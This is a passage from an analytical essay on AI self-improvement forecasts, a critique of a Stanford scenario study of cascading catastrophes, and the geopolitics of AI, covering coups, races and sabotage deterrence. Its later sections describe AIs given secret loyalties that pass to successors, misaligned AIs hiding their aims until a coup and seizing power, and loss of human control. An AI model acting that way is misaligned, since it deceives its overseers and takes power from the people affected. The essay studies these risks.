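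That extrapolation needs care because the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are of nearly equal difficulty for an AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale is more regular beyond 30 minutes, so comparisons with early models are more doubtful than comparisons among recent ones.

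The best models then became too capable for the test, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it released an update whose title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, AIs designed new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea of narrow self-improvement rather well, because the AIs are strongest where a computer can check the answer.

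The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's own index of benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, which would explain why the company sped up so much even though AI led only a quarter of the work.

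METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later figure look more impressive. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. In informal polls, employees guessed that AI let them work up to 12 times faster. METR rightly treated this as very weak evidence, because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

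In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the report as a sign that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Crossing that threshold wouldn't show that improvement has become self-sustaining, because computing power was still growing throughout the period METR studied, and a company can work twice as fast with AI without each improvement making the next one come sooner. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

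Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop. They multiply three elasticities: the return to research, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15%.

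Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. From these figures, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. They think the engineers overestimated, so the true figure is probably lower, and they conclude that AI progress had not become self-sustaining. They add that the gain per point is probably rising.

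This is the best attempt so far, but a plausible change in one poorly known number, the return to research, could reverse its answer. If the return were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, just below the 9%. This is only a rough check, because the two groups define research inputs differently.

Naam uses data from inside companies to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that AIs at OpenAI and Google handle far shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, he says, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had projected. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. His argument and METR's findings can both be right, since METR measured progress on well-defined tasks and he is writing about messy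 ones. It is still unclear which kind of task limits AI research, and the question can't be settled using r.

### How 2050 compares with current forecasts

Forecasters who expect rapid change mostly point to automated AI research. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. People at AI companies see evidence that others don't, but they also benefit when their product is seen as important. Outsiders were more cautious in a METR study of August 2025. Its experts gave a median 20% chance, and its superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) 8%, that the growth rate of computing power, adjusted for better software, would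 triple by 2029.

Barnett and Scher think AI could surpass people more broadly in the 2020s or 2030s. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt AI development before then. Undheim and Ahmad cite the economist William Nordhaus, who doubted in 2021 that AI would soon make economic growth accelerate without limit. For that to happen, AI would presumably have to take over every human activity, including changing flat tyres and reading bedtime stories to children. General AI only has to do intellectual work, so it could arrive early even if Nordhaus is right.

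Undheim's date for general AI is at least a decade later than the period Barnett and Scher consider. 2050 now looks late for automated AI research. If AIs took over that research around 2030, the scenario would need to explain why general AI took another 20 years. Possible explanations are that r turned out to be below 1, computing power ran short, or governments imposed a halt. Undheim and Ahmad's version with climate collapse does include a shortage of energy and computing power. The AI scenario on its own includes no such cause of delay, and fast progress in the 2030s would leave much less time for the social groups and their alliances to form. None of these forecasts gives a date for the point at which people can no longer withdraw AI's power.

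The quantum processors in the story have even less support, and the runaway AI scenario would work just as well with ordinary chips. Chan and colleagues attribute progress to better software and more computing hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues add data and human labour. Neither group lists quantum processors as a cause, and the acceleration METR reported happened without them. They could matter one day if they relieved a shortage of computing power, but only if they sped up the particular calculations that AI needs. In their combined scenarios, Undheim and Ahmad use the processors for other purposes, to run climate simulations and help with cyberattacks.

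### Whether "tipping point" is the right phrase

Undheim and Ahmad accept that one event might look like a "trigger", "domino" or "tipping point", but they consider these "linear and mechanistic metaphors" misleading. In their view, true calamities come from the interaction of many risks, and nobody can know in advance which one to stop. People who look for a single trigger will waste effort on it and neglect the other risks.

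The stages of runaway AI would have no fixed order, since general AI, self-sustaining improvement and the loss of control could come in different sequences or years apart. A row of dominoes, by contrast, falls in a fixed order after one push, and no domino gets heavier because another has fallen.

"Tipping point" is a defensible term because the change it describes is nonlinear. In the model above, progress speeds up if r, the strength of the loop, is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, so a small difference in r can change the outcome. The term becomes misleading when people take the threshold for a date or assume that it can't be crossed back, since r can rise above 1 for a while and then fall again as the easy problems run out. Undheim and Ahmad also describe a tipping point, whether or not they use the term, in a scenario where things change "abruptly" around 2050 and nobody can stop the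 AIs after that.

Their practical worry, that people who think in thresholds neglect other risks, is harder to judge because they offer no evidence for it. A threshold at least gives governments something specific to measure. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power. Anyone estimating the strength of the loop would need this information.

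A tipping point should also be hard to reverse, and no value of r can guarantee that. AIs that improve themselves still need electricity and chips, which people can refuse to provide. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But self-improvement could weaken this kind of control. Barnett and Scher point out that training a leading AI now takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes such projects relatively easy to find. If each doubling of software halved the number of chips needed, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would need about ten after ten doublings, and an inspector could easily miss so few.

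## How the Stanford study turned its stories into numbers

Turning a story into a graph requires deciding what to measure, how fast it would have grown anyway, and how much a disaster would change that growth. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad call their conversion "straightforward". They picked one or two key events from each story, chose 19 indicators with published data, projected each one to 2075, and altered the curves at the dates of the events. They then combined some of the stories and applied harsher rules.

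### The indicators

Undheim and Ahmad wanted 64 indicators but kept only 19, because many lacked good data or overlapped with others. They dropped several measures, including those of corruption, happiness, revolutions and the automation of work. The data for the remaining 19 come from bodies such as the World Bank and the UN, or from collections such as Our World in Data, and most of the records go back several decades. The table shows the yearly growth rates they took from those records. They give no rate for two of the indicators.

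| Group | Indicators and their past yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Transistors per chip (41%), internet-connected devices (11%), cost of sequencing a genome (−20%), submarine cables (16%), world energy use (2%) |
| Governance | Index of geopolitical risk, armed conflicts involving states (2%), World Bank governance scores (0.5%), military spending as a share of GDP (−0.7%) |
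| Economy | Patent applications (4%), trade as a share of GDP (1%), world GDP (3.5%), industrial robots |
| Social dynamics | Population (2%), migrants as a share of population (3%), human development index (1%) |
| Environment and health | Carbon dioxide in the air (0.4%), wildlife populations (−2%), share of adults who are obese (3%) |

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of what an economy produces in a year. Undheim and Ahmad present the indicators as proxies for larger developments that are harder to measure, which is reasonable when data are scarce. But none of the indicators tracks what AIs can do or how much governments and companies depend on AIs. The closest to runaway AI are transistors and industrial robots. The study's only health indicator is obesity, although people in its scenarios die of famine, war and disease.

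Some of the indicators measure good things and others bad ones, so changing all the growth rates by the same proportion can give the wrong result. In the data, wildlife populations shrink by 2% a year. Undheim and Ahmad usually represent a severe shock by halving the growth rate, which in this case would mean that animals died out more slowly during the catastrophe. They converted scales where they thought it necessary, and they give the example of an ecological curve that they inverted. As they explain, the inverse of an exponential function is a logarithm, but the inverse of a rising exponential also rises, so this step alone wouldn't turn a harmful indicator into a beneficial one.

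Growth of 41% a year for 50 years would put about 29 million times as many transistors on a chip by 2075, and growth of 2% a year would give the world 2.7 times as many people. Undheim and Ahmad concede that some of their technology growth rates are unrealistic over such a long period. They adjusted those projections slightly but largely kept to the original trends.

To compare such different things, the Stanford researchers rescaled each indicator to run from 0 to 1, then combined the indicators in each dimension into an index. They gave more weight to the indicators they considered more important, with GDP counting most in the economic index.

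### From events to growth rates

Undheim and Ahmad represent every disaster as a change in the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would take a quantity from its first value to its last. A "high" impact changes the rate by 50% of its existing value, a "medium" one by 30%, and a "low" one by between 0 and 10%. GDP normally grows by 3.5% a year in their model, so a high negative impact cuts its growth to 1.75% and a high positive one raises it to 5.25%.

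To see how mild such a shock is, suppose an index starts at 100 in 2025 and grows by 3% a year, reaching about 209 when the shock comes in 2050.

| Yearly growth from 2050 to 2075 | Index in 2075 |
|---|---|
| 3% (no shock) | 438 |
| 1.5% (growth halves) | 304 |
| 4.5% (growth rises by half) | 629 |
| −1.5% (growth reverses) | 143 |

Halving growth for 25 years leaves this economy almost a third smaller in 2075 than it would otherwise have been, but still three times as large as in 2025. Even if it shrinks every year after 2050, it is 43% larger in 2075 than in 2025. Undheim and Ahmad model most single disasters as slowing growth without reversing it. A calculation of that kind can't produce anything like an extinction, even if the story describes one.

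The Stanford study models deeper shocks on the Great Depression. It assumes that the effects last about a decade, with the worst in the first five to seven years. In the boom-and-bust scenario, GDP therefore falls immediately in 2050 and has probably recovered by 2075. In the climate scenario, a drought in 2055 destroys half of the world's food production, but GDP recovers within 20 years.

The world war scenario is the harshest of the five. Growth is negative on every indicator from 2055, and a nuclear winter brings an "80% reduction in 2025-level GDP" in 2070. If Undheim and Ahmad mean that output falls to 80% below its 2025 level, it would have to grow by 38% a year to return to that level by 2075, as it just about does in their graph. Such rapid growth is hard to reconcile with the severe stagflation (high inflation with little or no growth) they describe for the same years.

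### Why runaway AI appears as a boom

In the AI scenario, Undheim and Ahmad raise growth rates by half from 2050 to 2075. They assume that the boom lifts most of the indicators, although it mainly benefits elites, and they halve the growth of the social indicators. At their base rate of 3.5%, world GDP in 2075 would then be about 50% larger than without runaway AI.

The social indicators don't show a catastrophe either. Population is one of them, and it still grows by 28% between 2050 and 2075 if its growth rate is halved from 2% to 1%. So if one applies Undheim and Ahmad's rules literally, an extinction scenario ends with more people alive than when the AIs became unstoppable, and with a higher score on the human development index. They notice something similar in their synthetic biology scenario, writing that a story of extinction might turn out neutral or even positive "when looking purely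 at the economic logic".

Undheim and Ahmad's "massive growth" is modest for a boom, at one and a half times the usual rate. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, quotes a common definition of transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

Other researchers disagree widely about how much AI will affect economic growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots GDP per person to 2050 as implied by five studies, whose subjects range from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. Some economists expect AI to add a few percent to GDP over a decade, while some AI researchers expect explosive growth. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to AI researchers expecting general AI, which most economists don't. The low estimates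 also consider only recent models, such as GPT-4. A scenario in which AI takes over the world's institutions belongs with the high estimates, so Undheim and Ahmad's growth rate looks too low for their story.

### What GDP cannot register

A rise in GDP doesn't show who benefits or who is in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose economic influence while the usual statistics show a thriving economy. In this scenario, labour's share of GDP tends towards zero as AIs do more of the work. People might still live well for a time on investments or government payments, but AIs would make more and more of the decisions. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve the AIs' own operations, such as building vast computing facilities for purposes that mean nothing to people.

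Loss of control could happen without an economic boom. Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could come years before world GDP growth speeds up, at about the same time, or years later. Speeding up the whole economy requires AIs cheap enough to replace workers in many jobs, and companies must also build new factories and robots. But one very clever AI might be enough to run a political faction from behind the scenes, even if it cost a million dollars a day.

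Kokotajlo points to European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world GDP was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, so someone watching world GDP would have missed the conquest of much of the world. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy and offers it only to show that a takeover can come before growth accelerates. That possibility is a problem for a model that uses GDP as its main measure of harm.

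GDP can also be a poor guide to prosperity. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that real GDP growth is an average of the growth in different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. He imagines an economy that produces only food, with output rising by 5% a year, until somebody invents the string quartet. The number of performances grows by only 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people value extra food less and spend a larger share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls towards 1%, even though everyone has as much food as before and music too.

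Trammell accepts that richer countries are usually better places to live, and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over the long run. But he argues that this doesn't help much in comparing two possible futures with different technologies, which is what a scenario study does. He thinks that once general-purpose robots can build copies of themselves, prosperity could explode without an explosion in GDP, or the other way round. Runaway AI might therefore not produce the boom that Undheim and Ahmad assume.

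GDP is a better measure for the study's climate and war stories than for its AI stories. A famine or a nuclear war kills workers and wrecks factories, so output falls as people die. With AI, output could hold up even as people die, because machines may be able to do their work. In the machine economy that Critch and Tsimerman imagine, GDP would presumably keep rising while most of humanity starved.

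Undheim and Ahmad admit that they modelled the effect of every force on only one indicator, economic growth and decline, and they want future studies to include deaths. The other 18 indicators don't solve the problem, because a disaster enters all of them as a change in a growth rate.

### The combined stories

For combinations of disasters, Undheim and Ahmad had the index for each dimension shrink instead of growing more slowly, with "minimal rebound" before 2075. They do not say how negative the growth rates are.

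This new rule matters more than the choice of disasters. Under the old rules, runaway AI raises GDP growth and synthetic biology leaves it at its normal rate or above, so the two together should produce at least normal growth. AI multiplies growth by 1.5 and the long climate decline multiplies it by 0.7, so together they would multiply it by 1.05, making it slightly faster than normal. Yet Undheim and Ahmad's graphs show both combinations ending in a steep decline. They may be right, but then the decline comes entirely from the interaction effect, and the reasons for expecting that effect have to come from the stories.

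In the story that combines AI with synthetic biology, both fields are growing fast by 2025. They help to cure cancers, create crops that can tolerate a hotter climate, and begin to repair biodiversity. They also provide "means of effective population control", which Undheim and Ahmad don't explain. A laboratory leak in 2037 gets out of hand because AI makes the spread exponential. By 2050, the public is losing faith in governments, and people spend much of their time in virtual worlds and avoid the outdoors. After a second leak in 2067, synthetic compounds contaminate nearly the whole ecosystem. By 2075, only a global elite has safe drinking water, and disease is spreading among everyone else. The economy, which grew for most of the 50 years, can no longer support even a shrinking population.

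This story is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because it covers AI's contribution to the disaster in a single clause about exponential spread and doesn't say what the AIs did. It also includes climate change. Undheim and Ahmad write that people stay indoors because of extreme weather and biodiversity collapse, and that the second leak "completes the ecological disaster already caused by climate change". With three disasters instead of two, the graph can't show what AI and synthetic biology would do by themselves. The date of the first leak also differs between the original story (2047) and the combined one (2037), which matters because the study treats the timing of shocks as important.

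The scenario that combines climate collapse with AI has a better mechanism. The world economy shrinks in the 2030s while governments struggle to pay for capturing carbon. By 2050, climate simulations show beyond doubt that biodiversity will collapse by the end of the century, and the news causes social upheaval. A drought then destroys half of the world's food production, and the population falls rapidly. Governments are too busy with these emergencies to control AI, and elites give it access to secure networks. Most major governments collapse, followed by world trade, the UN and NATO. A few countries and other groups take over vast territories, where AIs monitor people and begin to run most things.

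In this story, climate change distracts the governments that might have restrained AI, and runaway AI destroys the institutions that might have dealt with climate change. This is the clearest cascade in the study, and a reader can question each link. But AI research also stalls for a time, when deep learning needs too much energy and the world runs out of clean power. A rule that makes everything shrink can't represent disasters that hold each other back in this way.

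Undheim and Ahmad also combine the boom and bust with climate collapse and a crisis of governance, and finally put all five disasters into the monster scenario. In that scenario, the industrialisation of Africa sets off a struggle in the 2030s for rare earths and metals such as cobalt. The great powers become militaristic, and in 2055 China invades Taiwan. The United States, Britain and Australia join the war, which spreads across the world. AI weapons and cyberattacks cripple the financial centres, and China gets the upper hand because it can manufacture faster. Heat then drives people out of the Global South, the European Union collapses and the United States splits apart. Elites only then hand the systems that everyone depends on to the AIs, and society collapses by 2071.

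For the monster scenario, Undheim and Ahmad multiply the damage by 1.1 to 1.3, though elsewhere they give the extra weight as 30%. The multiplier may have little effect. In the illustrative index above, growth of −1.5% a year led to 143 in 2075. If the multiplier applies to the growth rate, a factor of 1.3 makes this −1.95% and the final index 128, so five simultaneous disasters would still leave the world richer than in 2025. The index would show a collapse only with far larger negative rates. US output fell by nearly 30% in the Great Depression, and five such falls in a row, with no recovery between them, would take the index from 209 to about 35. Without the actual rates, readers can't tell how much of the monster scenario's decline comes from the multiplier and how much from the assumed negative growth.

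Five scenarios make ten pairs. Undheim and Ahmad modelled two of these, and a third with the governance crisis added. They combined AI and world war only in the monster scenario, along with everything else, so the study has no estimate of how much runaway AI would worsen a war or how much a war would contribute to runaway AI. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in AI and geopolitics, especially as conflicts between states already rise sharply in the AI scenario alone.

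### How many catastrophes are enough

The study's main question was how many simultaneous disasters would put the world on a path towards extinction. Undheim and Ahmad give three different numbers in the same paper.

| Place in the paper | Assumption about interaction | Disasters | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Two disasters do twice the damage of one | Five to seven | Severe impacts begin |
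| Abstract | A "modest interaction effect" | Three to five | A path towards extinction from economic decline alone |
| Conclusion | None stated | Two or more | A path towards extinction |

The numbers are less contradictory than they look because they rest on different assumptions. However, the conclusion presents the lowest number as what "our model found" without stating the assumption behind it. The discussion makes a much weaker claim, that "two or more" is only the point at which severe effects begin.

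It is also unclear what counts as one disaster. The study has five scenarios, so "five to seven" must include separate events within a scenario, such as the two laboratory leaks. But if each leak counts, the synthetic biology story contains two disasters and would meet the conclusion's threshold by itself.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how far the answer depends on the interaction. Suppose each disaster costs 10 points of damage, and society collapses at 50. If damage simply adds up, it takes five disasters. Now suppose that every pair of disasters does an extra 10 points of damage. Three disasters contain three pairs, so the total is 30 + 30 = 60, and three are enough. With n disasters and an extra k points for each pair, the total is

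10n + k × n(n − 1)/2

| Extra damage per pair (k) | Damage from 2, 3, 4 and 5 disasters | Disasters needed to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19, 27, 34, 40 | 8 |
| 0 | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 5 |
| 5 | 25, 45, 70, 100 | 4 |
| 10 | 30, 60, 100, 150 | 3 |
| 30 | 50, 120, 220, 350 | 2 |

The top row covers disasters that overlap, as when a war destroys factories that a depression has already closed. The threshold for collapse is as much a guess as the interaction between disasters. If the threshold were 100 instead of 50, and each pair of disasters added an extra 10 points, it would take four disasters to cause collapse instead of three.

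Undheim and Ahmad report the same sensitivity in their own model. When they assumed that disasters had an exponential effect on one another, the situation "dramatically changed", and even doubling the effect of each disaster when several coincided radically altered the time to recovery. This shows that the outcome depends heavily on how strongly disasters interact, although they treat it as a discovery about cascades. They didn't measure the strength of that interaction, so the study can't settle how many disasters are enough. They had expected it to take a great many and "regrettably" rejected that hypothesis, but it would have held up fairly well under their additive assumption of five to seven disasters.

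### Whether recovery is a result or an assumption

The abstract's main finding is that the world would recover from even a terrible single disaster within 25 years, as it has in the past, but might not recover from several that came close together around 2050. Both parts of this finding depend heavily on the inputs. For single disasters, Undheim and Ahmad assumed a decade of trouble followed by improvement, because that is what happened after the Great Depression. For combinations, they assumed negative growth with minimal rebound until 2075. Their later finding that most of the combined scenarios had no plausible path to recovery largely reflects that assumption.

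The graphs end in 2075, which adds to the effect, because a shock whose effects last ten years can't be over by then if it comes after 2065. Several of the worst events come late, including the explosion of the energy reactors in the third combination, in 2071. "No recovery in sight by 2075" might therefore mean a permanent collapse or an ordinary depression that has just started.

Recovery isn't wholly an input, since the depth of the fall also depends on the dates and size of the shocks. There are also reasonable arguments for the assumption. Undheim and Ahmad cite a study of wars between 1970 and 2008, after which foreign investment took 4.5 years on average to recover, and 19 years at most. All of those countries could draw on capital, food and expertise from a world that was mostly at peace. After a collapse that reached every country, nobody outside could help, so recovery would surely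 be slower than after those wars. This doesn't show that it would take more than 25 years.

Undheim and Ahmad defend their model as conservative, and they anticipate the criticism that it is dangerously so. They used historical patterns of decline and recovery, included no "doomsday" factor that changes everything at once, and left out the interactions between economic and other kinds of harm, which they think would make real disasters far worse. They point out that governments helped the recovery from the Great Depression, and that such help might not be available next time.

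The defence holds for what they left out, above all deaths, but not for the combined scenarios, which have a long decline with hardly any rebound. That is harsher than the Great Depression, which they used as their guide and in which output recovered sharply within a decade. They accept that governments could step in at any time and might avoid the worst outcomes, but the model's growth rates don't change with government action.

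Undheim and Ahmad suggest that future work use 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many indicators, perhaps with software for modelling complex systems. They avoided such software mainly because its results are hard to interpret. More indicators would help fill the gaps in health and AI, but would make the interactions harder to determine, because 19 indicators form 171 pairs and 190 form 17,955. For each pair, someone would have to estimate how strongly one indicator affects the other during a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

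## Effects on power within and between states

In most of the Stanford study's combined stories, governments fail before the worst happens, leaving nobody to organise food, medicine or peace talks. General AI could help cause that failure by letting a few people take over a state, or by drawing rival states into a race and then open conflict.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The ranking doesn't show how one risk leads to another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends tracing the path from each hazard to the final harm, which helps to identify where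 somebody could intervene.

### Ruling without cooperation

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to obey, civil servants to run the ministries, and workers to produce something to tax. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. Special forces never stormed the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

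In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check. They consider AIs that surpass the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The most likely plotters are the people closest to such systems: leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

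Replacing people with obedient AIs could make a plot much more likely to get the cooperation it needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot needs 20 officers and each has an 80% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is about 1%. If AIs that always obey take over 15 of the posts, the chance that the other five officers all comply is about 33%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but each officer replaced by an obedient AI is still one fewer person who could refuse.

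In the simplest version of the danger, a ruler fills the army and the civil service with AIs that are openly loyal to him. Somebody who controls an AI's training could instead give it a secret loyalty, which would be harder to notice. If AIs design their own successors, they could pass this loyalty on until they run the weapons of an army whose commanders believe they are in charge. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few senior people might have exclusive access to superhuman help with strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could use it to gain power gradually until they were ready for a coup. If AI research sped itself up as described earlier, one company could gain that kind of lead in months.

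*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists two ways a coup could begin outside the army. A private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. The leader might not need soldiers until late in the process, when he refuses to leave office.

The argument is convincing about the direction of change but less so about its speed. Seizing a country usually takes physical force at some point, and an army needs years to buy enough autonomous weapons to overpower the human soldiers who remain. Legislators would see the contracts and could object. This check would be weaker if the weapons had secret loyalties, because the purchases would look like ordinary modernisation.

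Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups. They want governments to oversee the projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would force a plotter to corrupt more than one. These measures would work better against a company than against a head of state, who may appoint the overseers and choose the suppliers.

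AI could also leave a state too weak to govern. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin describes scenarios of "decay", which include failures of connected infrastructure and small groups having very effective weapons. These scenarios resemble the slow accumulation of damage that Kasirzadeh describes. A frightened public might then accept an emergency government that relies on AI, so decay could lead to a coup.

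### What the coup argument adds to the Stanford story

In Undheim's story, social groups agree with the AIs' own agenda, whereas in Davidson and colleagues' report, the AIs carry out an agenda set by people. An AI that seizes a country for a plotter who asked it to hasn't run away by the definition used here, because the plotter can still stop it, even though the rest of the population can't.

The coup argument fills two of the gaps in the Stanford scenario. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, elites hand key systems to AIs for no clear reason, and a wish for power would give them one. It would also explain why every attempt at regulation fails for 25 years, since the people who should regulate AI could be using it to stay in office.

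A coup could then turn into a runaway. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that a plotter would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to seize power themselves, because he would have to trust them with the takeover and couldn't easily have people supervise them at the same time. The 20 officers who might have refused to help him might also have noticed the AIs disobeying him.

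This route doesn't require sympathy between people and machines, and it explains the hybrid ruling class better than Undheim's own account does. A ruler who has dismissed his human staff can't dismiss the AIs as well, whatever he comes to think of them. But the route depends on the separate assumption that the AIs have aims of their own and hide them until the coup; otherwise the result is a human dictator.

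### Why rivals cut safety

A race to build general AI can push two states to take risks that neither wants. The numbers in the table below are illustrative. Winning the race is worth 100 points, losing it is worth 0, and both states lose 100 in an AI disaster. Each state can either be careful or rush by skipping safety work.

If both states are careful, the chance of disaster is 5%. If only one rushes, the chance of disaster is 20%, and the state that rushes has a 90% chance of winning if there is no disaster. If both rush, the chance of disaster is 35%. When both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win.

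| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 42.5, B: 42.5 | A: −12, B: 52 |
| **A rushes** | A: 52, B: −12 | A: −2.5, B: −2.5 |

The 52 comes from multiplying the 80% chance of avoiding disaster by the 90% chance of winning 100 points, which gives 72, then subtracting 20 for the 20% chance of losing 100. A does better by rushing whether B is careful (52 instead of 42.5) or rushes (−2.5 instead of −12). The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both rush and end up far worse off than if both had been careful.

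The result depends on how bad the two governments think a disaster would be. If each loses 200 points in a disaster instead of 100, a state that rushes against a careful rival gets 32, while two careful states get 37.5 each. Being careful is also better against a rival that rushes, so the dilemma disappears without a treaty. Convincing evidence of danger might therefore slow a race by itself, even between governments that care only about their own countries.

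Fear of the rival can bring the dilemma back. Suppose a disaster is still worth −200 points, but losing the race is now worth −100 because the loser expects the winner to dominate it. Two careful states get −10 each, and a state that rushes alone gets 24. A careful state facing a rival that rushes gets −104, compared with −70 if it rushes too. Both states now rush, although they know the danger and would each be 60 points better off if neither did.

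Modelling the race as a single choice makes it look more hopeless than it may be. Governments make repeated choices over years and can answer restraint with restraint if they can see what the other side is doing. But role-playing exercises suggest that races are hard to avoid.

The race also makes a coup easier. A government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to keep its best AI secret and to concentrate the work in one project, which gives a few people exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, that governments use several suppliers and share more widely. Easing the rivalry between states would make this advice easier to follow.

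### The incentive to strike first

A state that is losing the race can also try to wreck its rival's project. Suppose again that losing does it 100 points of harm. An attack halves its chance of losing but brings retaliation that does 20 points of harm. If the state expects an 80% chance of losing, its expected harm is 80 points if it waits and 60 if it attacks (20 from the retaliation and 40 from the remaining chance of defeat). If it expects only a 30% chance, its expected harm is 30 points if it waits and 35 if it attacks. With these numbers, attacking becomes worthwhile once the chance of losing passes 40%.

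The danger therefore grows as one state pulls ahead. That state could promise never to use its advantage, but rivals would struggle to believe it, because nobody could enforce the promise after it had won. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The problem is especially serious if AI progress speeds itself up, since the trailing state might have only months in which an attack would still help.

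Heavier retaliation can discourage an attack. In this example, an attack never saves more than 50 points, so no government would launch one if it expected to lose 60 points to retaliation. Retaliation between nuclear powers could do far more damage than that, which makes an attack less likely but much more dangerous if it happens.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this incentive could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate and destroy it.

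The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that states have a reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), whether or not the rival could control it. A state that kept control could undermine its rivals' security, and one that lost control would endanger every state, including itself. A government that expects sabotage may decide that a bid for dominance isn't worth making.

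Sabotage could range from spying and covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states spell out the steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. A strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, and an inspection could show that no strike was necessary.

Critics at several research institutes, including RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have questioned whether states could see enough for this to work. The step from useful AI to a bid for dominance may be harder to recognise than a missile launch. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could measure the acceleration at the company only roughly. A foreign intelligence agency would have less access, and better software might let the most dangerous projects run on fewer chips, making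 them harder to detect.

False suspicions would be common even if the spies were good. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 5 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that the spies recognise 90% of those but wrongly suspect 10% of the harmless ones. On average they will suspect 14 projects, of which 9.5 are harmless, so about two-thirds of their suspicions will be wrong. Inspections would help by lowering the rate of false suspicion.

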